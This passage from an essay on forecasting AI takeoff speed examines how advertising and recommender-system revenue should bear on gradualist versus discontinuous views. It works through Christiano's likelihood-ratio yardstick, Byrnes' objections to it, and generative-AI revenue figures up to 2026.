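However, OpenAI relied partly on the advertising companies. It built its models with Google's Transformer, and Ilya Sutskever, its first chief scientist, had come from Google's AI research group. Some people had worked on both advertising software and language models, including Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, who had earlier helped build the software Google used to match advertisements to web pages. Without advertising profits, Google would probably have employed fewer such researchers, and the Transformer might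 have arrived later.

So advertising probably brought the arrival of general AI forward, perhaps by several years. That effect is important, but it gives little support to gradualism. The amount of money helps forecasters estimate how fast AI research can grow, but it doesn't show how useful AI will be just before it becomes transformative.

### Language-model methods in recommendation

Since 2024, techniques have moved from language models into recommenders. Zhai and colleagues began with the problem that older types of recommenders stopped improving at around 200 billion parameters, however much computing power Meta used.

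Their solution, HSTU, treats a person's history as something like a text. For Juan, the imaginary Facebook user, the history might be a spaniel photo, a skip, a running video, a comment, and so on. Given another video, the model predicts Juan's next action, much as a language model predicts the next word. Older recommenders used thousands of features that engineers designed, such as how often Juan clicked on videos about sport. HSTU learns most of this from the sequence.

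A standard Transformer did not work well, because training it for ranking often failed completely and its attention layers discarded useful information. Ordinary attention takes a weighted average of past items, so a hundred knitting videos can have the same effect as two. HSTU adds the items up instead, because the number of knitting videos someone has watched is a good sign of how much they like knitting.

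With these changes, recommenders began to improve predictably with more computing power, as language models do. In its tests, Meta measured error as the average log loss divided by the loss from always predicting the average rate. Each tenfold increase in computing power reduced this ratio by about 0.012, and the company regards a reduction of 0.001 as significant. The largest version had 1.5 trillion parameters, and a year of its training used nearly as much computing power as training GPT-3.

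Other companies adopted the approach. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Ding, Course and colleagues, 2026) lists Alibaba, LinkedIn, Meituan, Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. *Catalog-Native LLM* (2025) describes OneRec, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, which uses one Transformer to both find and rank videos. Earlier systems, like YouTube's, needed a separate model for each stage.

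Ding and colleagues also built Meta's next version, ULTRA-HSTU, using ideas from DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese language model. ULTRA-HSTU uses a user's last 16,000 actions. Comparing every action with every other would take about 256 million comparisons per layer, so the model compares each one with only a limited number of others. This and other changes gave more than 21 times as much improvement per unit of computing power when the model was running, and over five times as much in training.

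Meta uses similar methods for advertisements. Meta (2025) introduced GEM, a model on the scale of a large language model, and transfers what GEM learns to its other advertising models. Meta (2026) described the Adaptive Ranking Model, which makes models of that size fast enough to choose advertisements directly. Meta mainly measures conversions, which are purchases and other actions that advertisers want. BestMediaInfo's *Inside GEM, Meta’s ads foundation model that boosts conversions* reports GEM's early results, and Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most recent ones.

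| System | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| HSTU for ranking, 2024 (Zhai and colleagues) | 12.4% on the main measure of engagement, 4.4% on the main measure of consumption |
| GEM, second quarter of 2025 (BestMediaInfo) | About 5% more conversions on Instagram, 3% more on Facebook's feed |
| Adaptive Ranking Model, since late 2025 (Meta) | 3% more conversions and 5% more clicks per showing, for targeted Instagram users |
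| ULTRA-HSTU, February 2026 (Ding and colleagues) | 4–8% on engagement and consumption, 0.217% on top-level measures |
| Models of user histories, with other changes, August 2026 (Meta) | 6% more conversions on Instagram, 3% more on Facebook, 3.5% more clicks on Facebook advertisements |

These gains overlap and have different starting points, so they shouldn't be added up, and none of them is a gain in revenue. The size of a gain also depends heavily on the measure chosen. ULTRA-HSTU improved specific kinds of activity by 4–8%, but it improved the company's most important measures by about 0.2%, similar to the gain from two months of routine updates at Netflix.

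Still, a few per cent more conversions is a lot for a product that hundreds of engineers had already worked on for years. If advertisers paid in proportion, a 3% gain in conversions would be worth about $6 billion a year to Meta, based on its advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2025. It is less clear how long such gains can continue. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026) cautions that studies of scaling have not fully shown which real tasks still have useful room for improvement.

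### One technology or two

Recommenders and language models were probably separate technologies before 2022, so progress in recommendation was not necessarily progress towards general AI. Researchers tried small Transformers for recommendation as early as 2018, but the large systems depended on lookup tables and hand-designed features until about 2024. These systems improved after their designers borrowed ideas from language models, and there is little sign that important ideas went the other way.

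The two have since grown much closer. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reports that GEM has billions of parameters in dense layers, whereas the heaviest recommender from 2021 had roughly 230 million, judging by the average width of those layers. GEM trains on several thousand graphics chips, and Meta quadrupled its training compute in a year.

Recommendation models and language models grew partly out of the same earlier work and have partly merged, but they still differ. GEM still has trillions of parameters in lookup tables. Meta found that software for training language models did not transfer directly, partly because some users have histories of hundreds of actions and others of tens of thousands. Padding all the histories to the same length would have wasted up to half of the computation. Click predictions are also very sensitive to small rounding errors, as one would expect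 when the exact probability is used to set a price.

The recent gains in advertising are good evidence for Christiano's view that techniques for general problem-solving would also help with existing uses of machine learning, although the Transformer took about seven years to get from translation to the largest recommenders. A gradualist who reads the revenue of 2021 as progress towards general AI has to assume the reverse, that getting better at existing uses brings general problem-solving closer. In 2013, Google made its click model much better by giving each weight its own step size, but this did not make the model better at anything else.

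## How far the record should move a forecaster

How far the advertising record should move a forecaster depends on how likely that record was under gradualism compared with the opposing view. If it was twice as likely under gradualism, the odds on gradualism should double. A forecaster who thought the two views equally likely would then give gradualism a probability of about 67%, and one who started at 10% would end up at about 18%.

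In 2023, Paul Christiano tried to quantify this kind of evidence in *paulfchristiano's shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong. He used the revenue of general AI systems and left out advertising, but the same method works for it.

### Christiano's yardstick

Christiano asked how much AI would earn before it was powerful enough to double world output every year. On the gradualist view, general AI systems would earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before that point. On the discontinuity view they would earn less, but how much less is hard to say. He put the bottom of the range at $10 million a year, which he likened to ten people in a basement, and the top at $10 trillion.

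He then spread the discontinuity view's prediction evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale, so that each of the six tenfold steps gets a probability of one sixth. He guessed that "general and giant deep learning systems" would earn about $1 billion in 2023, which is two steps up from the bottom. If the discontinuity view were right, there was a one-in-three chance of takeoff before revenue reached $1 billion, which leaves a two-in-three chance of reaching it without takeoff. Gradualists had been nearly certain that revenue would reach that level. The evidence therefore favours gradualism by 3 to 2.

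For revenue of *R* dollars a year, the factor in favour of gradualism is

factor = 6 / (13 − log₁₀ *R*)

where 13 is the logarithm of $10 trillion. At $100 billion the factor is 3. Someone who starts at even odds would give gradualism 60% at $1 billion and 75% at $100 billion.

Rising revenue can only ever help the case for gradualism, which may look unfair. Christiano answers by comparing Alice, who expects the world to end at a known time, with Bob, who expects it to end at some random moment before then. Every uneventful day counts slightly against Bob, but if the world ends early, Alice is wrong and Bob wins outright. A takeoff in 2019, when general AI systems earned next to nothing, would have refuted gradualism in the same way.

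The factor compares only two views. Another participant pointed out that the calculation helps people who think general AI is impossible as much as it helps Christiano, since neither expected a takeoff by 2023.

### Adding advertising

Christiano's $1 billion can't include advertising models. Google alone earned $209.5 billion from advertising in 2021, and even if its models accounted for only 1% of that, the amount would be more than twice his figure. The models were certainly giant, so the word "general" must exclude them.

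For a forecaster who counts these revenues anyway, the table applies Christiano's method to the $356 billion of advertising revenue from 2021, to the tenth of it that may have depended on machine learning, and to the twentieth that may have depended on deep learning. It also varies the range, because Christiano said he would accept $100 trillion as a more generous upper limit, and some of his critics would start the range much higher than $10 million.

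| What counts as AI revenue | $ billion | $10 million to $10 trillion | $10 million to $100 trillion | $1 billion to $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General systems, 2023 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| A twentieth of 2021 advertising | 18 | 2.18 | 1.87 | 1.45 |
| A tenth of 2021 advertising | 36 | 2.45 | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| All 2021 advertising | 356 | 4.14 | 2.86 | 2.76 |

With Christiano's own range, counting all of the advertising revenue multiplies the odds by about 4.1, and counting a tenth of it multiplies them by 2.45. A forecaster who started at even odds would move to 81% or 71%. They could have calculated both figures in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed, and either would have moved them further than Christiano's calculation did a year later. The choice of which revenue to count affects the result more than anything that happened during that year.

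The method also works only if the forecaster chose the range before seeing the revenue, and for the larger factors that assumption is hard to defend. Nobody in 2021 could seriously have given a one-in-six chance that all machine learning would earn between $10 million and $100 million a year before takeoff, because Google's advertising had passed $6 billion in 2005. A forecaster who wrote down a range for all machine learning in 2018, when "Takeoff Speeds" appeared, would have had to start at around $100 billion. With a range from $100 billion to $10 trillion, the 2021 figure gives a factor of only 1.4.

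So the factor of 4.1 is meant for someone who has not revised their views since the early 2000s, and there may be such people. One participant in the 2023 thread recalled that Yudkowsky and his research institute used to stress a takeoff that would arrive before narrow AI had changed the world much, and credited Christiano with correctly predicting the opposite. If that is right, advertising counts against the older form of the discontinuity view. But this is one person's recollection, and they quoted nothing from the period.

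Revenue is also an awkward measure because, as Christiano mentioned, it depends on which transactions happen inside a firm and which happen between firms. Google runs its own click models, so it doesn't buy click predictions from another company. If a separate company owned the models and charged Google a tenth of its advertising revenue, about $21 billion of AI revenue would appear in the accounts without any change in what the models do.

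Christiano thought cost might be a more reliable measure. *Hyperbolic takeoff*, an essay on LessWrong, estimates that developers spent $1–10 billion on training large models in 2021. It relies on Ajeya Cotra's guess that the full cost of a model is 10 to 100 times the cost of its final training run. On Christiano's range, that spending gives a factor of 1.5 to 2, without counting advertising and two years before revenue reached the same level. The top of the estimate is probably too high. The multiplier implies that GPT-3 cost up to $1 billion, and a reader objected that OpenAI did not have that much to spend on one model.

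### Whether the other side had made a prediction

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, objected to the whole procedure. He doesn't regard language models as an early form of general AI, so his view of takeoff implies nothing about what they will earn. He compared his view to the law of conservation of energy, which implies nothing about how quickly tritium decays. It would be silly to claim that the law "implicitly" predicts a half-life between a femtosecond and the age of the universe, and then to trust the law less once somebody has measured the half-life. To forecast AI revenue, Byrnes would look at what the systems can do and how big the markets are.

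This objection is even stronger for click models, which hardly anyone regards as early general AI.

Christiano replied that a theory of takeoff, unlike the law of conservation of energy, has implications for what weaker AI will do. If weaker AI transforms the world first, then takeoff was gradual, whatever general AI does afterwards. Anyone who expects a sudden takeoff must therefore also expect weaker AI to stop short of transforming the world, and at some level of revenue that expectation has to start looking implausible.

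I think he is right about the commitment, but it doesn't get him to 3 to 2.

The discontinuity view implies that some level of revenue is improbable, but Christiano accepted that this level could lie entirely between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. For someone who holds that version of the view, neither $1 billion from language models nor $356 billion from advertising is evidence for or against it.

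Byrnes suggested that AI short of general AI might become about as important as the internet, the car or the printing press and then level off. He thought this would be enormous by ordinary standards but wouldn't much change how people should prepare for general AI. Christiano asked where the plateau would be, and what principle made $1 trillion possible and $10 trillion impossible. After thinking about it for part of the next week, Byrnes said he expected systems based on language models mainly to assist skilled people without replacing them, but he kept most of his reasons private and gave no dollar figure.

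He also argued that it had been easy to foresee that AI short of general AI could earn $1 billion, and that denying it would have been very unreasonable. By his figures, translation is an industry of about $60 billion a year, and tourists were already using a website called Babelfish in the 1990s even though its translations were terrible. Gradualists made the obvious $1 billion prediction along with a controversial one, that AI will earn something like $100 trillion before takeoff. Byrnes didn't think being right about the first should give them much credit towards the second.

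Byrnes admitted that he was guessing what people would have said in the past, but there is at least one forecast from before ChatGPT. *Hyperbolic takeoff* reports that the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was for the GPT models to earn $1 billion from customers over four to five years. Those forecasters didn't represent either camp, but $1 billion was evidently not a surprising number. If both sides took it for granted, Christiano's factor disappears and the advertising factors fall to 1.63 and 2.76, as the last column of the table shows.

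Christiano answered that it had not been obvious a network trained to imitate people could handle customer support, write marketing copy or help programmers. This is a good answer for language models, because the size of the translation market doesn't show whether one system could do all those jobs. It doesn't apply to advertising, where companies had been making money from predicted clicks since the early 2000s.

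### Calculators, scale and two kinds of thinking

Christiano also saw the revenue as a sign that deep learning could automate real mental work. Byrnes pointed out that pocket calculators do that too. If calculators don't count as progress towards general AI, anyone who says language models do has to explain the difference.

Christiano's reason was that he counted only systems that benefit strongly from more computing power, so that doubling the computation more than doubles their economic value. A calculator, by contrast, gives the same answers with twice the processing power. He called where to draw this boundary "the big ambiguity" and thought it debatable, but he considered it fairly clear that the new systems gained much more from scale than earlier ones had.

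The advertising models of 2021 fail this test almost as clearly as calculators do, since making them bigger improved them very little. Newer models improve with scale, but a few per cent more conversions is far less than a doubling of value. A gradualist who uses scale to answer the point about calculators therefore can't use the advertising revenue as evidence.

Google Search is a harder case. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, a 2025 study of how fast people have taken up AI, has a similar problem of definition. The speed depends on whether the count starts with ChatGPT, with GPT-3 two years earlier, or with the first Transformers, and Google was reportedly using Transformers in Search for billions of people before generative AI took off. One of these was BERT. If BERT accounted for even 1% of the $149 billion that Google earned from Search and its other properties in 2021, or about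 $1.5 billion, then a category that includes it had passed Christiano's mark two years early.

Another commenter defended Yudkowsky by arguing that mental work comes in a weak kind and a strong kind, and that only the strong kind grows into general intelligence. Click models are about as clear an example of the weak kind as there is. Their revenue, however large, might change a believer's estimate of how much weak thinking is worth, but it wouldn't be evidence against the theory. Only a system that did something weak thinking shouldn't be able to do would count against the division between the two kinds.

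Christiano wanted a list of tasks that weak thinking can't do. Without one, believers can decide after each new achievement that it took only weak thinking.

The commenter did grant gradualism a factor of about 4 in the odds, and said that Yudkowsky could accept this and still think a sudden takeoff more likely. The arithmetic is correct, since someone who was 95% confident of a sudden takeoff would still be about 83% confident. Christiano replied that even a factor of two is about as much as one usually gets when comparing realistic views of a messy subject. Ten such factors would take someone from 99.9% to 50%, so nobody can keep ignoring a couple of them every few years.

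But the factor of 4 applies to whether deep learning will lead to general AI, not to whether the transition will be gradual. Christiano had estimated that rapid growth in AI revenue and investment was almost certain if scaling up deep learning was going to transform the world soon, and about 25% likely otherwise. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff from a scaled-up language model can accept all of this.

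His method of asking how probable the observation was under each view seems better suited to advertising than the logarithmic range. Suppose that in 2005 a gradualist would have given a 90% chance that advertising chosen by machine learning would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2021, and a believer in sudden takeoff would have given 75%. These numbers are invented, but a much bigger gap is hard to justify, since Yudkowsky's arguments allow for profitable narrow systems. The two probabilities give a factor of 1.2, which moves a forecaster from 50% to about 55% confidence in gradualism.

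### The revenue of generative AI

Christiano's preferred category has since grown quickly. According to Epoch AI, the annualised revenue of the major AI companies rose more than tenfold in about two years from early 2023. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, had expected $90 billion by the end of 2026.

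In 2023 Christiano thought revenue was on track to reach $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner, and it went well past that. Todd's figure of $100 billion is a hundred times Christiano's $1 billion from about three years earlier. That means revenue grew by a factor of between four and five each year, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same companies. By comparison, Google's advertising revenue had grown by about 25% a year.

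With Christiano's range, $100 billion gives a factor of 3, twice what he calculated in 2023. If the top of the range is $100 trillion, the factor is 2.3. Neither figure rules out a fast takeoff. If growth of more than threefold a year lasted long enough, it would produce one under Christiano's test of world output.

Advertising is still the bigger business. Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 comes to about $258 billion a year, nearly all of it from advertising if the mix was similar to the year before. That is about two and a half times the $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But the $100 billion is nearly three times the $36 billion of 2021 advertising revenue that may have depended on machine learning. This second comparison is slightly biased toward generative AI. OpenAI would have almost nothing to sell without any model, but if it had to go back to last year's model,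 it would lose only part of its revenue, and much of that would go to its rivals.

For someone who accepts Christiano's category, the advertising record is now redundant. General systems earn enough that a forecaster can do the calculation from their revenue alone, without arguing about whether to include click models. Multiplying the two results, 4.1 for advertising and 3 for generative AI, to get a factor of 12 would be a mistake because it counts the same range twice.

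If a forecaster counts revenue from all machine learning, adding $100 billion of generative revenue to the $356 billion from 2021 raises the factor from 4.14 to 4.47. By that measure, the arrival of systems that can write essays and software mattered much less than the earlier growth of search advertising. This strange result is a good reason to think that the broad category was wrong from the start.

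The advertising record may still help in judging the plateau Byrnes described. Language models are too new for anyone to know where their revenue will level off, if it does. Click prediction is much older, and by 2022 it roughly fit his description. It was hugely profitable, but its accuracy was improving slowly and it had little visible effect on world output. Language models won't necessarily go the same way, but this case shows that a use of AI can bring in a few hundred billion dollars of revenue and still plateau.
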